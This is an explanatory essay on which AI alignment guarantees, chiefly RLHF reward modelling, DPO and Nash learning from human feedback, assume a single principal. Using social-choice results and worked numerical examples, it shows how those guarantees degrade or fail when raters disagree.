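# Which alignment guarantees depend on a single principal, and what happens to them when overseers disagree

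## What does it mean to assume a single principal?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to, or in ways that are good for people. Much of the work is experimental, but some is mathematical. Researchers write down a simplified model of a human and a machine, and prove that if the human behaves in a certain way and the machine follows a certain procedure, the outcome will be good by the human's own standard. Such a theorem is an alignment guarantee. Examples include guarantees that a system will learn what a person values from that person's choices, that a robot will let a person switch it off, and that a person who judges an argument between two AI systems will reach the right answer.

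A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an AI system is meant to act. The single-principal assumption is that all human input reflects one set of preferences, which the system is meant to serve. "The human" in these theorems is one person, or a group modelled as one person. In practice, a company may train a language model on the judgements of many raters, sell it to businesses and release it to the public, and these people do not all want the same thing.

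A single principal can be an institution as well as a person. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) counts an institution as a single stakeholder if it is so well organised and united that an AI system can model it as one human. The paper describes when real institutions meet that condition as an open research question. Most of the theorems also allow the principal to make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are random.

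### One human in three roles

The owner of a household robot can fill three roles. The owner is the target, because the robot works for the owner's good. The owner is also the source of the data, because the robot learns what that good is by watching the owner and asking questions. Finally, the owner is the authority, who can tell the robot that it did a job badly or order it to stop. Because one person fills all three roles, a proof can substitute one for another without explanation. The source's choices reveal the target's good, and the authority has a reason to stop the robot exactly when it is about to harm the target.

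Agency law by definition assigns two of these roles, target and authority, to the same person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the standard American statement of that law, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control.

When there are several people instead of a single principal, different people can fill the principal's roles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how this happened with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model. The ratings came from about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and ruled on edge cases in a chat room. Customers supplied the prompts, and a customer who wants people to spend as long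 as possible on a platform has a different goal from the people who use it. The model might also affect members of the public who had no part in the process. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of the comparisons, so for most items the data could not show whether the contractors disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train one system that is aligned to everyone's preferences at once.

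An overseer is anyone who supplies a system with feedback, demonstrations, verdicts or stop orders. The InstructGPT contractors were overseers, but it would be odd to call them the principals. Yet another group can hold the power to stop a system. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should weigh and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes them from people whose interests merely count, such as third parties in a conversation, and separately asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it. Critch and Krueger draw a similar line between instruction and control. Shutting a system down is in a sense an instruction, but it uses a channel meant to override the others, and nothing ensures that the same person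 holds every channel.

Once the roles separate, the claim that a system is aligned is incomplete unless it specifies the principal. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a system can be well aligned relative to one principal and misaligned relative to another at the same time. Baum (2020) made the related point that AI meant to follow society's views has no single view to follow until someone decides whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them.

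Researchers had noticed the single-principal assumption by 2020. Critch and Krueger observed that year that technical safety work had mostly studied one human delegating to one AI system. They doubted this arrangement would last, because outsiders will want a share in the control of any powerful system and its creators may disagree about how to use it. Also in 2020, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, defined a game in which one robot serves several people with different payoffs. Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, listed as a fundamental problem that "a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans", and regarded this as a limit of alignment in general more than of one training method. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment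 with Heterogeneous Preferences*, called the premise the "preference homogeneity assumption". It is still easy to miss in any particular theorem because it usually enters through the notation, as a symbol for value with no index to mark whose value it is.

### Rewards, policies and choices

That symbol is normally r, for reward. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, standing for how good it is. For a language model, r(x, y) is the value of giving answer y to question x. A policy, written π(y | x), is the rule by which the system acts: the probability that it gives answer y when the question is x. Training looks for a policy with a high expected reward,

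E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π(· | x),

usually minus a penalty for moving too far from the model that training started with.

Nobody observes r directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, raters compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model, which is a learned estimate of the reward function, to those comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it. The fitting step needs an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

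P(rater picks X over Y) = σ( r(X) − r(Y) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the two answers are equally good, the rater picks each half the time. The rater picks the better answer 60% of the time when the gap in reward is 0.41 and 88% of the time when it is 2. At a gap of 10, the rater picks the worse answer about once in 22,000 tries. A rater's inconsistency is useful because it measures how close the answers are. The formula depends only on the gap, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to every reward doesn't change any of the probabilities, so comparisons can at best determine rewards up to a constant. This is harmless for one person, since the constant does not affect which answer is best.

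With several people, we also have to define a welfare function, which combines their utilities into one score, W(r₁, …, r_N). Fickinger and colleagues give two standard examples, the sum r₁ + … + r_N and the minimum min(r₁, …, r_N), which is the utility of the worst-off person. For a single person, both reduce to that person's utility, so a theorem about one human can be stated without choosing between them.

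Adding a constant to a principal's values is harmless when there is only one principal, but it can matter when there are two. Suppose Ann values X at 1 and Y at 0, and Ben values X at 0 and Y at 1. If we add 5 to both of Ann's numbers, X and Y still have equal sums, but Y now has the higher minimum. If we add 5 to Ben's numbers instead, X has the higher minimum. Ann and Ben would each compare X and Y the same way in both cases, so their comparisons can't tell us which case we are in.

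### The same data from two populations

Suppose one rater compares answers X and Y many times and picks X 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, X's score is higher than Y's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which means the two are close and X is slightly better.

Now suppose that the comparisons come from a divided population. Sixty per cent of the people prefer X by 1 unit, forty per cent prefer Y by 10 units, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. A rater drawn at random picks X 60% of the time. If the dataset records no names, it is the same dataset that the lone rater produced, however large it grows. Yet the average person is better off with Y, by

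0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units.

A reward model fitted to these data ranks X first in both cases. With a single rater, the 60% reflects how close the options are in value, but in the divided population it is the share of people who prefer X and doesn't measure how much anyone cares.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this pattern formally in *Distributional Preference Learning*, using two populations. In the first, half the people gain 3 from switching to an alternative b and half lose 1, so b is better by 1 on average. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so b is worse by 1 on average. Comparisons split evenly in both populations, so a deterministic learning method receives the same data and must return the same ranking for both. That ranking is wrong for at least one of them, and more data would not help.

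Real people are not so consistent, and their inconsistency reveals some information about how strongly they prefer an answer. If everyone in the divided population chose by the Bradley-Terry rule, the mild majority would pick X only 73% of the time, and the overall share for X would drop from 60% to 44%. But with other numbers, the answer that wins most comparisons can still be worse on average. If 70% of people prefer X by 1.79 units and 30% prefer Y by 10, all choosing by the Bradley-Terry rule, X again wins 60% of comparisons, although Y is better on average by about 1.75 units. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that with at least two answers and two types of user, and any continuous model of choice, anonymous comparisons do not determine which answer has the higher average reward.

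A more philosophical objection is that one person's units may not be comparable with another's. If they aren't, "better on average" has no meaning, so the guarantee that training finds the better answer still fails, because it is undefined rather than false.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Raters can mark different answers for quite different reasons.

Noise is random variation around one underlying judgement. For example, a tired rater might click the wrong button one day and the right one the next. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) lists inattention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes as sources of noise, though an unclear guideline produces noise only if the same rater reads it differently at different times. Noise averages out as data grow. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model ranks answers by average utility if the deviations from that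 average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer.

Systematic error about a fact does not average out. Raters who believe that antibiotics cure influenza mark down an answer that denies it, and collecting more ratings from them only gives a more precise estimate of their mistaken judgment. Correcting their belief might help.

Differences of belief concern facts that are still unsettled. For example, two raters may both want fewer road deaths but disagree about whether a lower speed limit on a certain road would reduce them. Neither has made a demonstrable mistake, and better evidence could lead them to agree.

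People with different values can agree about every consequence and still rank answers differently. For example, one person may prefer blunt advice and another tact. Expertise does not remove such differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental health AI, reports disagreement among experts that was "framework-based and normative". Differences of belief and value can be hard to tell apart, since a rater who calls an answer harmful may be predicting its effects, condemning it, or both.

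Systematic disagreement consists of stable differences in errors, beliefs and values. Errors and differing beliefs weaken a guarantee by corrupting the source of its data, but they may leave its target intact, because overseers can still share the same values. When their values differ, there is no longer a single target, and no amount of information can identify the right answer until somebody chooses a welfare function.

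Anonymous comparisons do not record which kind of disagreement produced them, and the common practice is to treat all of it as noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three premises behind this practice: each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the true signal when raters disagree. The single-principal assumption lies in the third premise, while the first two can fail even with one rater. In data labelling, according to *NUTMEG* (2025), current statistical models of annotator competence also treat consensus as correct and disagreement as error, which risks losing valid labels from minorities. *NUTMEG* instead proposes assigning annotators to subpopulations and tries to filter out careless labels while keeping the stable differences between groups.

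### A test for guarantees

A simple way to find out how much a theorem depends on its single human is to replace that human with a mixture of people, each with their own rewards, beliefs or errors, and go through the proof until a step no longer holds.

For reward modelling this takes one step. Give the reward an index u for the person who holds it. The chance that a randomly drawn rater picks X is now

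E_u[ σ( r_u(X) − r_u(Y) ) ],

an average of curved functions. To read average rewards off the comparisons, the proof would need this to equal σ( E_u[ r_u(X) − r_u(Y) ] ), the curve applied to the average gap. The two agree when everyone has the same gap. In general they do not, because σ flattens out: a preference of 10 units moves the choice probability hardly more than a preference of 5.

The failure can become visible with three answers. Suppose half the raters value X, Y and Z at 3, 0 and −3, and the other half are indifferent. X then beats Y in 73% of comparisons, and Y beats Z in 73%. A single Bradley-Terry rater who matched those two rates would pick X over Z 88% of the time, but the mixed population does so only 75% of the time, so no single reward function fits all three rates.

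The test has three possible verdicts. A guarantee survives if it holds unchanged for the mixture. It degrades if it holds only in a definite weaker form, such as a bound on how much is lost or convergence to a different quantity. For example, a reward model whose raters disagree still converges, but to a ranking by a voting score called the Borda count. A guarantee vanishes if it is false or undefined for the mixture. The verdict can depend on the kind of disagreement, and the same guarantee may survive noise but vanish when the overseers' values differ.

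A guarantee may still be true when a step in its proof fails, since another proof might reach the same conclusion. Showing that a guarantee is false requires a counterexample, meaning a population for which the premises hold and the conclusion does not. The 60/40 population is a counterexample to the claim that a reward model fitted to anonymous comparisons ranks answers by their average value.

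## What does a reward model learn when its raters disagree?

Judged by average value, a reward model learns the wrong ranking from the 60/40 population, but it can learn the right one from other divided populations. Under idealised conditions, the ranking it learns is always a Borda ranking, and the proof is a short extension of the guarantee for a single rater.

### The guarantee for one rater

Developers usually fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the rewards that make the observed comparisons most probable. Suppose they draw pairs of answers to one question from some pool, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of comparisons that y wins against z. With unlimited data, fitting minimises the loss

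L(r) = −E[ P(y ≻ z) · log σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ],

where y and z are independent draws from the pool. At the minimum, a tiny change in r(y) leaves the loss unchanged. This gives one equation for each answer y:

E_z[ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) ] = E_z[ P(y ≻ z) ].

The left side is the predicted win rate of y against a random answer from the pool, and the right side is its actual win rate.

If a single Bradley-Terry rater with reward function r* made all the comparisons, then P(y ≻ z) = σ( r*(y) − r*(z) ), and r* solves every equation. The loss is convex and flat only in the direction of adding the same constant to every reward, so maximum likelihood recovers r* up to a constant. The mix of answers in the pool does not affect this result, because r* matches the win rate of every pair.

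### Why several raters do not add up to one

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of X beating Y, ln( P(X ≻ Y) / P(Y ≻ X) ), equal the reward gap r(X) − r(Y). Around a circle of three answers the gaps cancel:

[ r(X) − r(Y) ] + [ r(Y) − r(Z) ] + [ r(Z) − r(X) ] = 0.

A single rater's three log-odds must therefore sum to zero. Pooling raters averages their probabilities instead of their log-odds, so the pooled log-odds usually don't sum to zero. For the earlier population in which half the raters were indifferent, they sum to about 0.86.

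Other populations produce a larger misfit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider pooled comparisons in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two thirds of the time. Three equal groups of perfectly consistent raters, with the rankings X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, would produce these numbers. No reward function fits them exactly, because the three log-odds would have to sum to zero and they sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. A reward model whose features could not distinguish X from Z would hide part of the conflict without resolving it.

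### The learned ranking is a Borda ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues study the general problem of hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, or a random error. In their model, each option a has a utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context. The rater picks a over b if u(a, z) > u(b, z), and is equally likely to pick either if the utilities are equal. Since the reward model never receives z, it can learn from the data only the probability that a rater picks a over b, averaged over z.

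Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company trains it on feedback from customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. As in the 60/40 population, a mildly annoyed majority outvotes a minority with much more at stake, and the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

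With only two options, the learned ranking follows the majority. With more, option a gets a higher learned reward than option b exactly when a has the higher Borda count (Siththaranjan et al., Theorem 3.1). An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the pool.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest proof, which starts from the win-rate equation above. The derivation of that equation doesn't assume that the comparisons come from one rater. The equation's right side is the Borda count of y, and its left side is f( r(y) ), where f(t) = E_z[ σ( t − r(z) ) ] is the same function for every answer and always increases with t. An answer with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher reward, and vice versa. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

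The ranking then shapes the system's behaviour through reinforcement learning. If training reaches its theoretical optimum, the answers with the highest Borda counts increase most in probability relative to the starting model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when the pool is uniform, an option's Borda count equals its average percentile across raters, where each rater's percentile comes from that rater's own ranking of the pool. The count discards how strongly a rater prefers an option, except through the number of other options that preference moves it past. This is why the Pell Grant information loses. Compressing extreme preferences can also be an advantage, since a system that caters to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

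### Majorities and averages

If everybody prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks that answer higher. But it can fail to rank first an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two. But if each colour gets a point every time a person ranks it above another colour, red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would put red first.

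One might hope that a reward model at least finds the option with the highest average utility whenever majorities favour it too. Proposition 3.3 of Siththaranjan and colleagues rules this out with three options:

| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

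In their construction, a beats b and c with 60% of the vote each, and b beats c with 90%. The majorities and average utility both rank the options a, b, c, but the reward model puts b first because b beats c by such a wide margin. Solving the win-rate equations gives b a reward about 0.15 higher than a's, so the fitted model predicts that b beats a 54% of the time, when the actual rate is 40%. This error arises because maximum likelihood matches each option's overall win rate rather than the result for each pair.

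Developers could apply a different voting rule to the same data. If they take a majority vote among several raters on each pair and then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the winners, the model ranks options by Copeland's rule, that is, by how many majority contests they win. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers do take majority votes because they consider the minority labels noise.

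This freedom is limited because anonymous comparisons record only a vote share for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare two electorates of two voters each. The voters rank the options b-a-c and c-a-b in the first electorate, and a-b-c and c-b-a in the second. Every pair splits evenly in both, so the comparison data are identical. But a is nobody's first choice in the first electorate and one voter's first choice in the second, so no method can count first choices from these data. Among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, only the Borda count and its rescalings can be computed from pairwise vote shares.

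### The line between noise and systematic disagreement

Theorem 3.2 is the earlier result that the learned ranking matches average utility if the deviations from each option's average are independent and identically distributed across options.

The proof compares two options, a and b, where a has the higher average utility. Against any third option c, a wins at least as often as b does, because a's utility has the same spread as b's but a higher average. In direct comparisons, a beats b more than half the time. So a has the higher Borda count and, by Theorem 3.1, the higher reward.

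This is the favourable case, in which disagreement is ordinary noise. Theorem 3.4 covers the general case, in which raters may differ in stable, patterned ways. It shows that no deterministic algorithm that receives anonymous comparisons can rank options by average utility for every population. The proof uses the pair of evenly split populations described earlier. Together, the two theorems show that the guarantee about average utility holds under noise but can fail when raters disagree systematically.

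Whether raters' deviations distort the ranking depends on how they are spread over the options, which does not always match the everyday distinction between random errors and stable tastes. Stable tastes do not distort the ranking if each person's liking for one answer is unrelated to their liking for the others and all answers divide people equally. Differences in values rarely meet these conditions, because someone who dislikes one blunt answer tends to dislike others, and an answer about abortion divides people more than an answer about fractions. Even a single rater's random errors can distort the ranking if they affect some answers much more than others.

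Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such a case with simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, utility is twice the number in one hidden context and zero in the other, and the two contexts are equally likely. Average utility therefore equals the option's number throughout, and the options near 1 are the best. From this description, the Borda count of an option numbered a works out to a + 0.1 below 0.8 and (a + 0.1)/2 from 0.8 upwards. The best fifth of the options therefore score between 0.45 and 0.55, the same as options numbered 0.35 to 0.45. The rewards learned in the simulation closely followed the Borda counts, not the averages. The result would be the same whether the zeros came from half the people or from every person half the time.

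Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility in Theorem 3.4 to raters who make random errors. If we multiply everyone's rewards in any population by 100 and add indifferent people until the original members make up 1% of the total, the average rewards stay the same, but every pair now splits within half a percentage point of 50/50. A larger multiplier and proportionally more indifferent people bring the data as close to coin flips as we like. Since we can do this for every possible ranking of the averages, an algorithm whose sample size depends only on those averages cannot beat a random guess in every case.

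The curvature of σ is again the obstacle. Halpern and colleagues note that if the probability of choosing an answer rose linearly with the reward gap, the average gap could be recovered from the average choice probability. Knowing which comparisons came from the same rater can also help, and methods that use rater identity rely on this.

### Is average utility the right target?

Shirali and colleagues argue for average utility, the standard of success used so far, with a result about which standards are well defined. Suppose a developer has complete comparison data for every type of user, labeled by user, and wants to combine the users' rewards for each answer into one score. The comparisons fix each user's rewards only up to a constant. A usable rule must therefore rank the answers the same way whatever constants we add to different users' rewards.

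Their Proposition 3.1 states that, under mild regularity conditions, only affine rules pass this test. An affine rule is a weighted sum of the users' rewards plus a constant, and equal weights give the average. Strictly, a rule can also apply an increasing function to that sum, since this leaves the ranking unchanged. Only affine rules pass because a comparison between two answers may depend only on each user's difference in reward between them, and a continuous rule that meets this condition must use a weighted sum of those differences. The minimum fails, as the example of Ann and Ben showed, and so does the product of utilities.

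The argument is weaker than it may look. It rules out the minimum only because comparisons don't determine each person's zero point, so a developer who could fix the zero points another way could use the minimum. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and acknowledge that policymakers might give disadvantaged people more weight. The units also come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats more consistent choices as a sign of larger reward gaps, so a careless rater looks almost indifferent and counts for little in the average.

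Even so, average reward is a well-defined target that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal. The Borda count can be computed from them, and it does not change when we add constants to people's rewards. Proposition 3.1 does not apply to it because it scores an answer partly by what people think of the other answers in the pool.

### The same people, a different pool

The pool also affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's reward as the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised its probability, and fits that reward by the same maximum likelihood method. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO also orders answers by their Borda count against the pool.

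They illustrate the consequences with two equally common types of user, both choosing by the Bradley-Terry rule:

| Answer | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The best answer on average is y₂. If y₃ makes up 2% of the pool and y₁ and y₂ split the rest equally, DPO ranks y₂ above y₁. If y₃'s share rises to 4%, DPO ranks y₁ above y₂, even though no user's preferences have changed.

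A small change is enough to reverse the ranking because the two types of rater nearly cancel out in direct comparisons, where y₂ beats y₁ by only 50.2% to 49.8%. Against y₃, y₁ wins 57% of the time and y₂ only 52%. Once y₃ makes up more than about 3.7% of the pool, that difference outweighs y₂'s narrow direct lead, and y₁ ranks higher. This could not happen with a single Bradley-Terry rater, because the better answer would have the higher win rate against every opponent.

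Random error that wouldn't change the ranking with one rater can change it when raters also disagree systematically. With all three answers equally common in the pool, DPO prefers y₁. If both types of rater become more erratic, so that every reward gap counts for half as much in their choices, DPO switches to y₂.

In practice, the pool of candidate answers is partly accidental, because the language model that generates them may produce twenty paraphrases of one idea and a single version of another. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that adding near-duplicates of an answer can change the rewards of unrelated answers. Giving less weight to answers that resemble many others fixes this, but someone then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

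### Why middling answers do well

Shirali and colleagues also construct a case in which the compromise wins. Three equally common types of user rate summaries by length:

| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average, and no type strongly favours them. But types A and C prefer medium to short, and types B and C prefer medium to long. Medium summaries therefore win slightly more than half of their comparisons with each alternative, and DPO ranks them first.

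Medium wins each comparison with only 50.3%, so its learned reward is just 0.013 above the others. With a penalty weight of 1 and a uniform starting model, DPO would produce the three lengths almost equally often. Under the same conditions, the policy that maximises average reward would produce short and long summaries each about 1.4 times as often as medium ones. The larger loss in this example is that strong preferences for short or long summaries have almost disappeared from the learned rewards.

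*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this could help explain why aligned models can feel like "the safe average", independently of any deliberate safety training. This is plausible, but bland answers can have other causes, such as instructing raters to penalise anything risky.

### How often this happens with real opinions

Shirali and colleagues looked for such effects in real surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one question, Pew asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with no stated leaning (7%). They estimated each group's reward for each response from how often the group chose it, then calculated the results that comparisons between responses would produce.

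With all responses equally common in the pool, the Borda count put "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. The average reward put "not at all likely" first, which Republicans ranked first and people with no leaning ranked second. Shifting a fifth of the pool's probability between responses was enough to change the Borda winner.

The researchers picked this question as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, they found that some change in the pool would alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases (20%) and the top response in 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the probability was enough. For most questions, the Borda ranking from a uniform pool matched the ranking by average reward, possibly because the groups gave similar answers. The researchers calculated these results from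 survey responses and did not have anyone compare pairs of chatbot answers.

### What trained reward models do

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can receive any reward independently of the others. Real reward models compute rewards from shared features, so the rewards are not independent. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. This can happen because the same weights have to fit every comparison, and fitting the other comparisons can reverse the unanimous one. Training such a model may therefore not produce the Borda ranking.

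Experiments with language models suggest that the damage depends on the training method. Shirali and colleagues simulated three groups of raters who preferred long, short and medium-length texts, and trained Meta's open model Llama-3-8B on their anonymous comparisons. The resulting reward models matched the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for policies trained with DPO.

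Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a sharper conflict using a public dataset of chatbot answers from Anthropic. Half of the labels marked the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, and the reward model's training data did not show which standard applied to which label. The researchers then tested the model on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. It scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness labels. The researchers attribute part of the vulnerability to pooling the labels, because a harmful response can be so much more helpful than a refusal that it gets the higher combined score.

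## How much is lost, and which methods or data reduce the loss?

A wrong ranking does little harm if the misranked answers are about equally good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss using distortion, a quantity from voting theory. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method delivers, given unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 3 means that in some population average utility is only a third of what it could have been.

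Ratios only make sense on a scale with a fixed zero, so Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1. A person with utilities u picks x over y with probability

σ( β · ( u(x) − u(y) ) ).

The number β, which the paper calls the temperature, sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. At β = 0, people choose at random. If they choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is ln 99, or about 4.6.

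With a single rater who makes many comparisons, maximum likelihood recovers the utilities and the distortion is 1. With many raters who never make mistakes, even the best randomised voting rule has a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of answers. Mistakes help reduce the distortion because people make more of them when they care less. Gölz and colleagues show that under the choice rule above, some methods have a distortion that depends only on β, however many answers there are.

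### The least that any method can lose

Suppose β is 4.6 and 18.7% of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 81.3% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Answer a then wins half of its comparisons with each alternative, and the alternatives tie with one another. If each person supplies only one comparison, every result is as random as a fair coin flip, so no method can identify a except by luck. The average utility of a is 0.187, while that of every other answer is 0.081. When there are many answers, a method will therefore usually choose one whose average utility is lower than a's by a factor of about 2.3.

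If we shrink the majority's 0.1 towards zero and rebalance the groups, the ratio rises to a limit of

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

D is 2.34 at β = 4.6 and close to β/2 when β is large. It is the slope of σ near zero, 1/4, divided by the average slope from 0 to β, (σ(β) − ½)/β. Because σ flattens as preferences grow, ten people with a preference of 0.1 move the win rate more than one person with a preference of 1, though the total utility at stake is the same.

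### What reward modelling loses

If training can move the policy any distance from the starting model, reward modelling and DPO both always return the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that the resulting distortion is at least about β for large β, and never more than D². At β = 4.6, their formulas give bounds of 3.1 and 5.5.

An example with three answers shows where the extra loss comes from:

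| Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.1% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 81.5% | 0 | 0 | just over 0.05 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

At β = 4.6, a ties with b, and c narrowly beats b. If nearly all the answers in the pool are copies of b, the Borda count depends almost entirely on how an answer does against b, so c comes first, even though it is the worst of the three on average and a is about three times as good.

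Developers usually limit how far training can move the policy, and this can greatly increase the loss. Suppose β = 10 and one person in 2,000 values b at 1 and the other answers at 0, while everyone else values a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1. Almost nobody prefers a or b to c, but the minority raises b's win rate against c slightly above a's. If most answers in the pool are c, a and b are rarely compared directly, and the reward model ranks b above a.

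This would be harmless if the policy could switch to c, which has the highest reward. But suppose the starting model gives a and b nearly equal probability and almost never produces c, and the limit on drift lets training shift probability between a and b but not to c. Training then moves almost all the probability to b, which has an average utility of 0.0005, compared with 0.1 for a. The loss is a factor of 200, and in constructions of this kind it grows exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each comparison independently, the loss has no bound for any β.

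The example requires a pool very different from the starting model's own answers. In many training runs the two are similar, and Gölz and colleagues do not settle how large the distortion can be in that case. Dependent pairs are easier to find in practice. For example, Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

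### Learning from win rates instead of rewards

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats training as a game between two players instead of reducing the comparisons to one score per answer. Each player chooses a policy and tries to win as often as possible. Both policies answer the same question, and a randomly drawn person picks the better answer. The method looks for an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time against any opposing policy. Such a policy exists because the game is the same for both players, so neither can have an advantage.

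Suppose 30% of people rank three answers X-Y-Z, 30% rank them Y-Z-X, 30% rank them Z-X-Y and 10% rank them Z-Y-X. X beats Y with 60% of the vote, Y beats Z with 60%, and Z beats X with 70%. A reward model trained on an even mix of their comparisons puts Z first, and strong training makes the system always answer Z, although 60% of people would rather have Y. Every fixed choice has this problem, since a majority prefers some other answer to each one.

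The equilibrium policy answers X a quarter of the time, Y half the time and Z a quarter of the time. Against an opponent who always answers Z, it wins

¼ × 30% + ½ × 60% + ¼ × 50% = 50%,

and the same sum gives 50% against X and against Y. Y gets the largest share because it beats Z, which would otherwise exploit X. If one answer beats every other by majority, no mixing is needed and the policy always returns that answer. It would pick blue in the earlier example of five people choosing a colour. With a real language model nobody can list all the answers, so developers approximate the equilibrium by training the policy against versions of itself.

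The guarantee has a short proof. For any person with utilities between 0 and 1, the chance of preferring x to y exceeds one half by at most

β · ( ¼ u(x) − t · u(y) ), where t = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

This bound is linear in the utilities, so it still holds when we average them over people and answers. Let U_N be the average utility of the equilibrium policy and U* that of the best permitted policy. The equilibrium policy beats the best one at least half the time, so ¼ U_N − t · U* cannot be negative. Therefore U*/U_N is at most 1/(4t), which equals D, the smallest upper bound on this ratio that any method can guarantee.

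The pool of answers plays no part in this argument, and a limit on drift changes nothing as long as both players obey it. For reward modelling, the corresponding proof has to compare the winning answer with the pool and then the pool with the best answer, so it pays the factor twice. At β = 4.6 the results are:

| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least 2.34 | at least 2.34 |
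| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Reward modelling or DPO | between 3.1 and 5.5 | grows exponentially with β; unbounded for dependent pairs |

So the single-rater guarantee degrades under Nash learning, to a known fraction of the best average. For reward modelling with dependent pairs it vanishes.

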